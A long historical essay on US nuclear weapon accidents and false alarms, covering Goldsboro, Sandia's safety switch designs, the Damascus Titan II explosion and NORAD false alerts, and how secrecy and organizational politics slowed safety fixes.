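In the United States the armed forces hold the nuclear weapons, but civilian laboratories design them. Sandia, in Albuquerque, is responsible for the parts that make a bomb explode when its crew intends it to and prevent it from exploding otherwise. Until 1975 the laboratory worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. If a bomb's safety switch turned by itself on an airfield, the military personnel who saw it worked for a different institution from the engineers who could redesign the switch.

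### Two bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over North Carolina and the aircraft broke up near Goldsboro, killing three of its eight crew. The bomber had been on airborne alert, a practice in which the Strategic Air Command kept armed aircraft flying so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from the plane. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

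Earlier American bombs had travelled with their nuclear core in a separate container, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion unless somebody had already inserted the core. The Mark 39 had its core sealed inside, so its safety depended on switches and pins. In an attack, the crew would pull out the pins with a lanyard, freeing a small generator. They would also turn a switch that sent a 28-volt signal to the "ready-safe" switch inside the bomb. The remaining steps were automatic. As the bomb fell, a cable pulled free and started the generator, pressure switches sensed the altitude, a parachute opened, a timer ran, and batteries came on. A crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

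In *The final switch* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes a 1987 Sandia safety history by R. N. Brodie that goes through these devices one at a time. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a Sandia analysis, written within weeks of the crash, that adds what happened to the second bomb.

| Device | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
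| Pins that the crew had to pull | The twisting aircraft pulled them out | Sandia's accounts differ |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer and high-voltage battery | Both worked | The timer did not start the battery |
| Ready-safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | The impact turned it to "armed" but broke its contacts |
| On hitting the ground | The crush switch sent the firing signal | The bomb broke apart |

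Accounts differ even on whether the second bomb's conventional explosives detonated. Brodie wrote that they did. According to the official public summary, there was no explosion. Stevens, an engineer who led Sandia's safety work, reprinted that summary in his history of the subject, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). One part, which contained uranium, was still missing after crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland, and the Air Force then bought the right to forbid digging there.

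In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately told a meeting of defence and State Department officials that in two crashes, one in North Carolina and one in Texas, only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. Yet for years the military insisted that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating.

Parker Jones, who ran a weapon safety group at Sandia, came to a similar view in 1969 while checking a popular account of the crash, which overstated the bomb's yield and made other mistakes. He titled his two-page memo "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One was of no use in the air, and the plane's break-up had defeated two others (Lincoln Daily News, 2013). He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe (KVPR,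 2013), and concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act while researching *Command and Control*, his 2013 book on nuclear accidents, and the *Guardian* published it that September.

### How close was it?

When the memo came out, some readers thought the danger exaggerated, partly because a hydrogen bomb is very hard to set off by accident: all the explosive charges around its core have to fire at the same instant. That is a good reason to doubt that a fire or a knock would cause a full nuclear explosion. But Wellerstein points out that it doesn't apply to Goldsboro, where the bomb's own firing system was at work and would have fired the charges together.

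A better argument is that the last switch worked. In a film Sandia made for its own staff, an engineer says that some people could fairly claim the bomb "worked exactly like designed". The crew had not armed it, and it did not go off. However, the film also mentions about thirty other incidents in which the ready-safe switch had operated accidentally, and adds that the Goldsboro bombs were fortunate not to have the same fault.

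Nobody can turn this into a probability, because nobody knows how many opportunities the switch had to malfunction. But it had evidently malfunctioned in ordinary service, and a wing coming off is a harsher test, so the official claim that there was never any danger was wrong. Jones's phrase is accurate about how many barriers were left, but not about how likely the last one was to fail. The best evidence that it could have failed is the switch on the second bomb, which the impact turned to "armed".

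The National Security Archive at first concluded that the second bomb had come closest to exploding, but corrected itself two days later after hearing from Schlosser. The analysis it was working from still had passages blacked out, and such gaps can mislead even careful readers.

The memo might have been kept secret to protect a design or to protect a reputation. The Mark 39 left service in the mid-1960s, so by 1969 there were none left to protect. But other bombs still had switches that a plain electric current could turn, and that information could have helped a saboteur. This was a real reason for secrecy in 1969, though it weakened as safer weapons replaced the old ones. It never applied to Jones's overall verdict, which he could have published in one sentence without describing any components. The memo may have stayed secret for so long simply because nobody had asked for it.

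### What reached Sandia

Sandia's engineers heard about Goldsboro immediately. The Air Force invited one of them to join its response team, and the laboratory had its analysis ready in February. As the aircraft broke apart, it had pulled the pins that the crew were supposed to pull with lanyards. The engineers already knew about this weakness and had designed a kit to remove the lanyards. The kit would have helped, but it was still on its way to the Air Force when the bomber crashed. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, had wanted to remove the lanyards as early as February 1959, for operational reasons. After the crash, the Air Force took bombs of this type off deployment until it had altered them.

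Weapons engineers heard about smaller events less reliably. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, drafted a survey of weapon safety for which he had to collect accident data from armed services that the National Security Archive calls "recalcitrant". He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel to report all accidents and incidents to the Atomic Energy Commission, which suggests that no good channel existed. In 2014 the Archive still could not establish whether or when the department had done so.

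Such a channel mattered most for events that nobody would investigate. Experts from all over the country investigate a bomber crash, but when a switch turns by itself during loading, a technician may simply turn it back. If thirty bases each see that happen once, only an engineer who hears from all of them has much chance of learning that the switch is defective.

Pride was also an obstacle. In the late 1950s Sandia developed sensing devices that kept a missile warhead from arming until they detected the forces of a real flight. Its engineers called them "goof-proofers" because they guarded against handling mistakes. According to Stevens, the Air Force bluntly told a mid-level Sandia manager that it had no "goof off" personnel. A different name might have caused less offense, but the officers were also denying that their people made the mistakes the devices guarded against.

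Sometimes the barrier was formal. In the mid-1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, ran a study of how to improve the nuclear stockpile. They invited a Sandia engineer to work on it full time, but did not give the results to Sandia or to the agency Sandia worked for, even though everyone concerned had clearances.

### What the accident lists count

In 1981 the Defense and Energy departments published summaries of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. They included only events with a serious result, such as a detonation, a fire, contamination, the loss of a weapon or a danger to the public. Schlosser's book describes an internal count of more than a thousand weapons involved in accidents or lesser incidents between 1950 and 1968.

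Most of the difference between the public and internal figures comes from incidents, in which a weapon might have been dropped, bumped or wrongly wired without any lasting harm. These were near misses or less, and nobody had promised to publish them. The public list also counts events while the internal one counts weapons, so Goldsboro is one entry in the first and two in the second. The figures therefore don't show that officials hid 97% of the accidents.

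For a designer, though, the incidents could be more useful than the accidents. Sandia National Laboratories kept a third, much narrower list, covering faults between 1961 and 1974 in the circuits that aircraft use to monitor and control their bombs. Its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces a summary of that list. The public list included the locations of bomber crashes, but not the fact that a particular kind of switch kept turning by itself.

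In 1997 the Energy Department issued rules that classified any detail about an accident on the public list that went beyond the published summary. Stevens was then writing his history of weapon safety and wanted as many specialists as possible to read it. He reprinted the official paragraph on Goldsboro, explained that the rule prevented him from discussing the accident, and moved his own comments to a classified version.

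Even Stevens's pared-down version did not circulate as widely as he wanted, because the Energy Department raised its classification to secret, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The Archive doubts that all the passages still blacked out are sensitive. Some may well be, since the book discusses how somebody might launch a missile without authority. But in 2021 the department released a far fuller version of Sandia's 1961 report on Goldsboro, which makes the 1997 rule look much too broad. No published document shows whether the officials who applied that rule to Stevens were concerned about bomb design, embarrassment, or only following the rule.

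### A switch that cannot be fooled

In 1968 William Stevens took charge of a new nuclear safety department at Sandia. That January, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs had crashed near Thule, Greenland. The Pentagon ended its armed alert flights after the crash, seven years after the Goldsboro accident (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The Pentagon had also just rewritten its safety standard because Carl Walske, its senior civilian for atomic weapons, had noticed that the old one was ambiguous.

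A typical requirement had limited the chance of a premature nuclear explosion from a failed component to one in a million, without specifying what that figure applied to. If it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in a hundred, which Walske thought no politician could accept. His new standard allowed a chance of one in a billion for each warhead over its lifetime in normal conditions, which reduced the stockpile's risk to one in 100,000. For a warhead in an accident, he allowed one in a million. Walske assured the Atomic Energy Commission that the new standard would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop.

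Stevens distrusted such numbers because he had seen contractors produce tiny probabilities they could not support. He told his staff to find a design whose safety did not depend on calculation, so that they could put the parts on a table, say how each would behave in a fire or a crash, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. He set a goal of improving safety by orders of magnitude within about two years. If they failed, they would go back to ordinary development work.

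Stan Spray, who led the group, burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave. Heat could char a circuit board until its plastic, normally an insulator, conducted electricity. Melted solder could run into a gap and connect two wires that the designer had kept apart. In a fire, current could therefore bypass a safety switch still set to "safe" and reach the detonators by a path that was not on any wiring diagram.

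In the design that came out of this work, a barrier encloses everything needed to fire the bomb and keeps out stray electricity. The only way through it is a "strong link", a tough switch that closes when it receives one particular pattern of electrical pulses. The old switch would turn for any suitable current, whereas the new one needs a pattern that a broken cable is very unlikely to produce.

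No switch survives every fire, so the designers put a "weak link" inside the barrier. The bomb can't detonate without this part, which fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire hot enough to ruin the strong link will already have disabled the bomb.

Sandia and its partner laboratory at Los Alamos also recommended an explosive that a crash or fire would be much less likely to detonate. Even without a nuclear explosion, ordinary explosives going off inside a bomb can scatter plutonium, as they did at Thule and, two years earlier, at Palomares in Spain.

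The Air Force did not always use the new devices after they were installed. The B61-5, the first bomb to have them, stood alert in Europe on ageing F-4 fighters that could not send the coded pulses in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the pulses as late as possible before take-off. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft waited on peacetime alert without one of the bomb's two main protections against a nuclear explosion.

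### The Fowler letter

The new safety devices could be built into new weapons, but thousands of older weapons lacked them. Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the accident reports. By the end of the year, he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed fitting the safety devices to the older bombs on alert, and his superior, vice president Glenn Fowler, agreed.

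The first opposition came from inside Sandia. At a management meeting on 1 February 1974, two other vice presidents argued that newer weapons would replace the old ones anyway, that the money should go to research, and that recommending repairs would suggest Sandia had been imperfect. The first two are reasonable arguments about priorities. The third was about the laboratory's reputation, and the vice presidents made it in a closed meeting where everyone was cleared to hear the facts.

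Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, who listened and did nothing. On 15 November they put their concerns in writing, in what became known as the Fowler letter. They listed seven weapons to retire or refit and four to replace, counting tactical and anti-submarine versions of the same bomb separately. They asked the government to tell the defence secretary about the risk. They also asked it to keep the weapons off quick-reaction alert, in which armed aircraft wait ready for take-off, until it had dealt with them, except where national security absolutely required it. Sandia made nineteen copies of the secret letter. Peurifoy later wrote that it had destroyed "plausible deniability", since officials who had been told in writing could no longer claim ignorance.

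The Pentagon official most concerned was Donald Cotter, who had promoted safety switches when he worked at Sandia. He and Graves visited the laboratory, where Spray showed them charred and crushed components and explained what each had done. Sandia called this the Burned Board briefing. Stevens reports that the two men reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". By mid-1985 the engineers had given the briefing about 245 times, and by 1990 roughly 5,000 people had heard it, many of them Sandia staff.

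The government's main response was to commission studies. A joint review in 1975 and 1976 was technically excellent, in Stevens's opinion, and Sandia's later analysis identified four weapons that needed urgent attention. But because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, senior officials thought it acceptable to study the matter further and improve the stockpile gradually. Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers made the same mistake when they credited a manager for a spacecraft that had survived by luck. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle, and it made some changes, but the four weapons were still a concern years later.

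Most of this account comes from the engineers. Stevens took part in the dispute, and the National Security Archive cautions that a full history would also need the views of the military commands. The commands had a reasonable case, because repairs cost money and take weapons off alert, and during the Cold War a bomb that failed to work when ordered was also a danger. Carlson himself had written in 1959 that nobody could have useful weapons without giving up some safety. Still, the officers and officials seldom showed that Spray's tests were wrong, and mostly objected to the cost, the timing and the implied criticism.

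Outside help finally broke the deadlock. In 1988 a panel led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, reported that attention to safety had waned. Its example was the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. The W69 had been on Fowler's list of seven in 1974. Officials sidestepped that report too. Then Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in 1989, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn asked what the energy secretary, James Watkins, thought of the problem. Peurifoy said Watkins had not heard of it, and Glenn then told Watkins himself. In spring 1990 the *Washington Post* published the story, with Peurifoy among its sources. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took the missiles off the alert bombers, and at the end of the year he made the ban permanent.

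The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists led by Sidney Drell to look into the matter, and in December 1990 they recommended the new safety devices and the less sensitive explosive for the whole stockpile. Peurifoy retired a few months later. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy wished he had been braver, because he had followed the secrecy rules for most of his career even though he thought officials used them to cover up mistakes.

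Those secrecy rules had a legitimate purpose here, because a briefing on how heat and stray current defeat a safety switch could also help a saboteur. But that risk cannot explain why the warning took fifteen years to reach a cabinet secretary who was in charge of the laboratories and cleared to read anything they wrote.

### The missile at Damascus

The Titan II missile was dangerous even without its warhead. It was as tall as a nine-storey building and held about 85,000 pounds of fuel and 163,000 pounds of oxidizer, a liquid that makes the fuel ignite on contact. In 1965 a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers. In August 1978 an oxidizer leak at a silo in Kansas killed two airmen. Oxidizer had also leaked earlier that year at a silo near Damascus, Arkansas.

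Sandia National Laboratories was worried about the warhead, which at nine megatons was the most powerful in the American arsenal. A 1977 study, part of which Sandia reprinted in the B61-7 report, proposed improving the warhead's electrical safety, starting in the 1979 budget year and finishing in 1980. The proposal does not establish whether anyone had modified the warhead at Damascus before the accident there.

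On 18 September 1980, a 21-year-old repairman in the Damascus silo dropped a socket from his wrench. It fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced the missile, and fuel sprayed out. *On the Brink*, Scott Sagan's review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, retells what followed. The local commander wanted to open the silo to let the vapour escape. Senior officers at Strategic Air Command headquarters overruled him because they feared that, with the silo open, an explosion would throw the warhead into somebody's backyard. They sent two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, into the vapour to find a way to stop the leak. Livingston switched on a fan, which probably made a spark, and the missile blew up. The explosion threw the warhead through the silo's door. It landed about 200 yards away, and its explosives did not go off. Livingston died of his injuries.

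The Air Force said that nobody had ordered Livingston to turn on the fan. Kennedy strongly disputed this. Even if the Air Force was right, the fan was the last step in a sequence that began with a dropped socket, and a missile that a dropped socket can destroy has a design problem. The substitution test from the first section applies here, because another mechanic sent into the same room would quite likely have tried the fan.

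Afterwards the secretary of the Air Force told the press that he believed the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate", and added that accidents happen. The service would not publicly confirm or deny that the missile had carried a warhead. It followed this policy for all nuclear weapons to keep an enemy from learning which sites were armed. The policy made little sense in Arkansas, where the Titan II's purpose was already public and local officials needed to know what was lying in the field. Secrecy did not justify the secretary's assurance, which was false given that two earlier accidents had killed 55 people.

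Sagan credits Damascus and similar accidents with prompting the links described above, but Stevens's chronology suggests otherwise. His department had invented the links by the early 1970s, and the first bombs with them entered the stockpile in 1976. The accidents of 1980 did give Peurifoy better evidence. Three days before Damascus, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Peurifoy showed Senator Glenn a photograph of that fire.

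### A damaged missile in Colorado

Secrecy about smaller accidents continued after the Cold War. On 17 May 2014, three airmen were troubleshooting a Minuteman III nuclear missile that had failed a test in its silo near Peetz, Colorado. According to the Associated Press, which broke the story in January 2016, their errors caused $1.8 million of damage to the missile. The Air Force suspended their certification for nuclear work and opened an accident investigation.

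At the time, a retired general and a retired admiral were reviewing the whole nuclear force for the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel. He had ordered the review after a series of failures, including cheating on missile crews' proficiency tests. The Air Force reportedly did not tell the reviewers about the damaged missile. An unfinished investigation would have been a fair reason not to discuss the cause, but the Air Force could still have told them that the accident had happened. They were cleared to hear about it, and they were looking for this kind of weakness in training and maintenance.

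The Air Force finished its accident report in November 2015 and classified it. Such reports are normally public because they come from the accountability investigation, not the privileged safety board. The Air Force released a short summary, saying that the details were too sensitive to publish and that the accident had injured nobody and had not endangered the public. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether the full report describes how to disable a missile or mostly describes three badly trained airmen, so they cannot tell what the classification protects.

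In 2017 the Pentagon stopped publishing the overall results of inspections at nuclear bases, including whether a unit passed or failed. It said adversaries could learn too much from them about weaknesses in the force. An enemy could learn from a failing grade which base was having trouble, but little about what the trouble was. The grades had also been among the few facts about these units that outsiders could check. When a missile unit at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed an inspection in August 2013, the result became public within days. Since the change, a commander whose unit fails has had to explain the failure only to people with a security clearance.

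## False alarms and near-misses on nuclear alert

A false warning of nuclear attack is much easier to forget than a bomber crash, because it may leave only a log entry and the memories of the people on shift, while a crash leaves wreckage that somebody has to explain. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, searched formerly classified American archives for both kinds of close call. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used these cases to test the optimistic theory drawn from the aircraft carriers against Perrow's normal accident theory.

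The optimists credited safety to backup systems, strict discipline and learning by trial and error, and the nuclear forces had worked hard at all three. Those forces also had generous budgets and the attention of presidents who dreaded an accidental war, and no American nuclear weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan therefore thought they were a hard test for Perrow's theory. Failed backups and unlearned lessons there would be stronger evidence for the theory than the same problems at a badly run chemical plant.

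Sagan chose cases where Perrow's theory predicted that trouble was most likely. Robertson lists the main cases as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Thule bomber crash, and the warning system run by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Sagan then used the nuclear alert of October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, to check whether the Air Force had learned from earlier mistakes.

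He expected four obstacles to learning. The cause of an event is often ambiguous, so people can draw whichever lesson suits them. Organizational politics favours explanations that spare the powerful. People who fear blame write faulty reports or none. Secrecy keeps even an accurate report from others who could use it.

### October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American forces went on higher alert. American missile-warning radars mostly faced north, so the Air Force hurriedly assigned three other radars to watch Cuba in a project called Falling Leaves. They were at Moorestown in New Jersey, Thomasville in Alabama and Laredo in Texas.

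On 28 October, Moorestown's operators warned NORAD of a missile heading for Tampa, Florida, but nothing exploded. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Falling Leaves (radar network)*, someone had inserted a test tape at the radar site, and another suspicious track, over Georgia later that day, turned out to be a satellite. In other retellings of Sagan's account, a satellite came into view while the tape was running, so the operators saw a simulated attack and a real object together. This is Sagan's problem of ambiguous causes, and the remedy depends on which account is right. A rule against running tests during a crisis would address the problem if the tape alone was at fault, but if a satellite contributed, the radar sites also needed better information about what was in orbit.

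The alarm at Moorestown on 28 October reached NORAD quickly, but readers of the official history were less likely to learn its lesson. McMullen, Volan and colleagues, historians on the Air Force's own staff, wrote *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* and explained in the foreword that they had not tried to assess the experience. Their pages on Falling Leaves describe how a contractor converted the Thomasville radar, which began its watch before dawn on 30 October. Those pages omit the Moorestown alarm, which came before Thomasville was ready to contradict it.

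The omission was not necessarily a cover-up. The historian was covering the air division that operated Thomasville, and Moorestown was not one of the division's radars. The same chapter openly describes problems that disrupted the division's work. A squadron of radar aircraft complained that it had received too little notice and that higher headquarters had bypassed its commanders, and the division agreed about the bypassing. The false alarm, by contrast, ended within minutes and did not disrupt anyone's work.

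The Air Force also closed the study to all foreigners, although it had made an exception for Canada on some of the messages the historians cited. Canadian officers served in NORAD, so some of the people who might have to judge the next alarm were not allowed to read even this incomplete account.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the danger was an unauthorized launch. The first Minuteman missiles were nearly ready, and the local unit had accepted them before Boeing's technicians finished their tests. The base's *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* describes how General Power of the Strategic Air Command ordered Colonel Burton Andrus to find a way to launch them. The design required crews in two separate control centres to agree on a launch, but only one centre was ready, so Andrus's airmen had to "kluge the system". Air Force accounts differ on whether the first missile went on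 alert on 26 or 27 October.

Sagan concluded that officers at Malmstrom had seriously breached the safety rules by giving themselves the ability to launch without orders from above. When investigators came after the crisis, somebody altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out. This was a clear case of faulty reporting, and Power's order helps to explain it. The officers had broken the rules while doing what their general wanted, so an honest report might have embarrassed him as well as them. The public heard only the result, when the Air Force revealed at a ceremony on 11 December that ten of the missiles had been ready for combat during the crisis, according to *Minuteman intercontinental missile declared operational*.

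At 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, airmen at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas intercontinental missile while crews were fitting nuclear warheads to other Atlas missiles nearby. The launch was a test scheduled before the crisis, and the missile carried no warhead. Leaders in Washington did not know about it. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account and adds that, fortunately, Moscow had no early-warning satellite to detect the launch.

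None of Sagan's four obstacles quite fits this event. Its cause was clear, and there is no sign that anyone falsified a report. The launch had gone to plan, so the base had no mishap to report. Somebody had to consider the test schedule and the crisis together to recognize the danger, but the officials managing the crisis were concentrating on Cuba.

Another test launch that day did lead to a correction. A Titan II rose from Cape Canaveral and appeared on the Moorestown radar, whose operators had to establish that it was heading safely out over the Atlantic. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of mishaps, which follows Sagan where sources conflict, radar sites were to get advance notice of such launches from then on. In this case, the people who had been alarmed could identify the problem, and fixing it took little more than a telephone call.

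### The bomber over Thule

The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, as a backup. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could look down and report whether an attack had destroyed it or only a cable had failed. On 21 January 1968, cushions that a crew member had brought aboard blocked a heating vent and caught fire. PS Audio's *Command and Control*, which retells Schlosser's book, describes how the crew bailed out of the smoke-filled bomber after it lost power. The plane hit the ice seven miles from the base.

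Sagan saw that this backup could cause the kind of false warning it was meant to prevent, a danger its planners had missed. If the bomber had crashed into the radar station and one of its hydrogen bombs had detonated, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same moment, and sensors at Thule would have reported a nuclear explosion. A Soviet surprise attack might well have begun in the same way.

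Sagan's scenario was improbable because the bomber had to crash on the station and one of its bombs had to produce a nuclear explosion in the crash, which none of the four bombs did. But the scenario did not require the Soviet Union to do anything, and the planners could have removed the risk by sending an unarmed aircraft.

Secrecy made this hard to notice, because an analyst would have had to know what the bomber was doing there, what it carried and how the explosion sensors worked. Denmark, which governs Greenland, had publicly refused to have nuclear weapons on its territory, so both governments had a diplomatic reason to say little about the flights. Sagan also found that some crashes of B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs had disappeared from the official histories, so a planner who relied on them would have underestimated how often such aircraft crashed.

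Backups can also make people careless. In The American Scholar, Sagan gave an example from August 2007, when airmen at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under the wings of a B-52. Nobody checked them because everyone assumed that somebody else would. The pilots flew to Louisiana thinking the missiles carried conventional warheads, and the aircraft spent more than 24 hours on runways without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

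### The alarms that became public

By the late 1970s NORAD was combining data from satellites that detected the heat of a missile's engine and radars that tracked the missile. When something looked threatening, duty officers at four command posts conferred by telephone. If they were still worried, they held a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. The last step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, records 147 initial conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. There had never been a missile attack conference.

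One of the four followed an alarm on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Engineers had been using NORAD's working computers to test software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had appeared on the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

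The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) uses declassified papers to trace what happened next. The story reached the newspapers within days. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and was especially worried by reports that top American leaders had not known about it at the time. US officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought this reply insulting. He had warned that false alerts were not rare and that people were complacent about them.

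In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the Air Force's chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the false alarm, although he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Three more false alerts followed, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different. The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the numbers made no sense.

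The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending. To find the fault, engineers ran the live system in the same configuration until it failed again on 6 June, when the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

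The best-known story about these alarms may have the wrong date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call at about three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was about to wake the president when another call cancelled the warning. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that exercise tapes caused the warning, which points to November, and the National Security Archive used that date. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June. June fits better because the hour matches and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros. A June date would also mean that newspapers were right to report in November that top leaders did not know about that month's alarm.

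### Whether publicity brought the fixes

In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO, Congress's audit office, considered the November and June alarms preventable. The table shows the main repairs, including later ones that GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, described to a House subcommittee.

| Weakness | What changed |
|---|---|
| Engineers tested software on the live system | A separate test site, costing $16 million, began work in September 1980 |
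| Line checks looked like attack warnings | NORAD changed their format |
| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | It added a display and automatic checks for errors |
| Bomber crews went on alert at any sign of attack | The duty officer was normally to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first |
| The Joint Chiefs made NORAD use unsuitable standard computers | They lifted the rule in August 1981, but the computers were still in use in 1985 |
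| A power cut could stop the computers for five or six minutes | Uninterruptible power was due in November 1985 |

The separate test site is the best evidence that publicity helped. Before the November alarm, NORAD's engineers had asked in private for a separate test computer and were refused for lack of money. In December 1979 Senator Gary Hart, concerned about the alarm, visited NORAD and heard about the refusal. Approval, which normally took 12 to 18 months, then took less than two months. The sequence does not prove that Hart's interest produced the money, since an imaginary Soviet attack on the Pentagon's own screens was itself a strong argument for funding the site.

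The June repairs were so cheap, and the faults so obvious once engineers had found them, that NORAD would probably have made the repairs anyway. Public audits had also brought some change without a scare. In 1978 GAO criticized the way NORAD's computer contracts were split among several offices, and NORAD took over the last of them in September 1979, two months before the first of the famous alarms. The same audit had also called for better computers, with less success. Publicity seems to have helped most with changes that insiders already wanted and that needed only money or approval.

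Publicity did much less to get the expensive work of replacing the warning system's computers done. The Department of Defense promised in 1982 to replace them by 1987. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testified that the replacements would not be ready before 1992 and that false events had not stopped. The House committee had asked for quarterly progress reports, but defence officials thought this was "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher's staff found no sign that anyone was sending them.

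Organizational politics shaped how the false alarms were explained. Defence officials told the press that a 46-cent chip had failed, which was accurate, but they left out the design that let one faulty chip generate a false warning of a Soviet attack. Hart and Goldwater complained that procurement rules treated warning computers like payroll computers. Jack Brooks, the House chairman after whom the procurement law was named, then asked GAO whether the law was to blame, and GAO concluded that it was not. Brooks had an obvious interest in that answer, but the evidence supports it. NORAD had bought its computers in the usual 34 months, and the delay came afterwards, while it was trying to make them work.

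Even the chip's role in the false alarms remained slightly uncertain. In July 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

### The argument of 1994

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about Sagan's book. Perrow was delighted with the book and wrote, in a passage that Sagan's publisher quotes, that Sagan had brought accident theory "much closer to maturity". He especially welcomed Sagan's attention to power and group interests, which his own theory had given little attention. An organization may fail to learn because its machinery is hard to understand, but also because the people in charge prefer not to learn.

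In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that Sagan had treated the Berkeley group's fieldwork as a promise that good organization prevents accidents. The group had chosen organizations where an accident of Perrow's kind was always possible, and asked how they avoided one from day to day. It had not claimed that others could easily copy them or that their safety record would last. La Porte and Rochlin made a similar complaint about Perrow in a joint rejoinder, and considered the two approaches complementary. Sagan maintained that the approaches lead to different expectations, and called for more study of the politics of safety.

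La Porte and Rochlin were right about their own work, whose limits they stated carefully. Sagan's criticism applies better to the managers and consultants who turned that work into a set of rules to follow. The theories still disagree on the practical question of whether adding another backup makes a system safer. The Thule accident suggests that the answer depends on how the backup could harm the system it protects.

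Perrow welcomed power and interests as explanations, but Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that adding them to Perrow's theory replaces it instead of extending it. Sagan's cases partly support this objection. Complexity and tight coupling explain the danger at Thule and the false attack warning caused by a chip, but not why somebody altered evidence at Malmstrom or why NORAD could not get money for a test computer. A simpler machine would not have solved either of those problems. Sagan's evidence is stronger on why organizations fail to learn than on whether accidents are inevitable.

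### What the absence of war proves

Defenders of the nuclear forces can argue that the safeguards and the learning must have worked, because there has been no accidental nuclear war. Hart and Goldwater said something close to this about June 1980, when people correctly judged that the machines were wrong. They were right about that night, and starting the bombers' engines did not commit anyone to an attack.

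The long record without an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose the chance of such a war has been the same every year since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949. If that chance were one in 1,000 a year, the probability of 77 years without an accidental nuclear war would be 93% (0.999^77). At one in 100 a year it would be 46%, and at one in 20 only 2%. The record therefore makes one in 20 very hard to believe, but it favours one in 1,000 over one in 100 by only about two to one. At one in 100 a year, a person who lives to 80 is more likely than not to see an accidental nuclear war.

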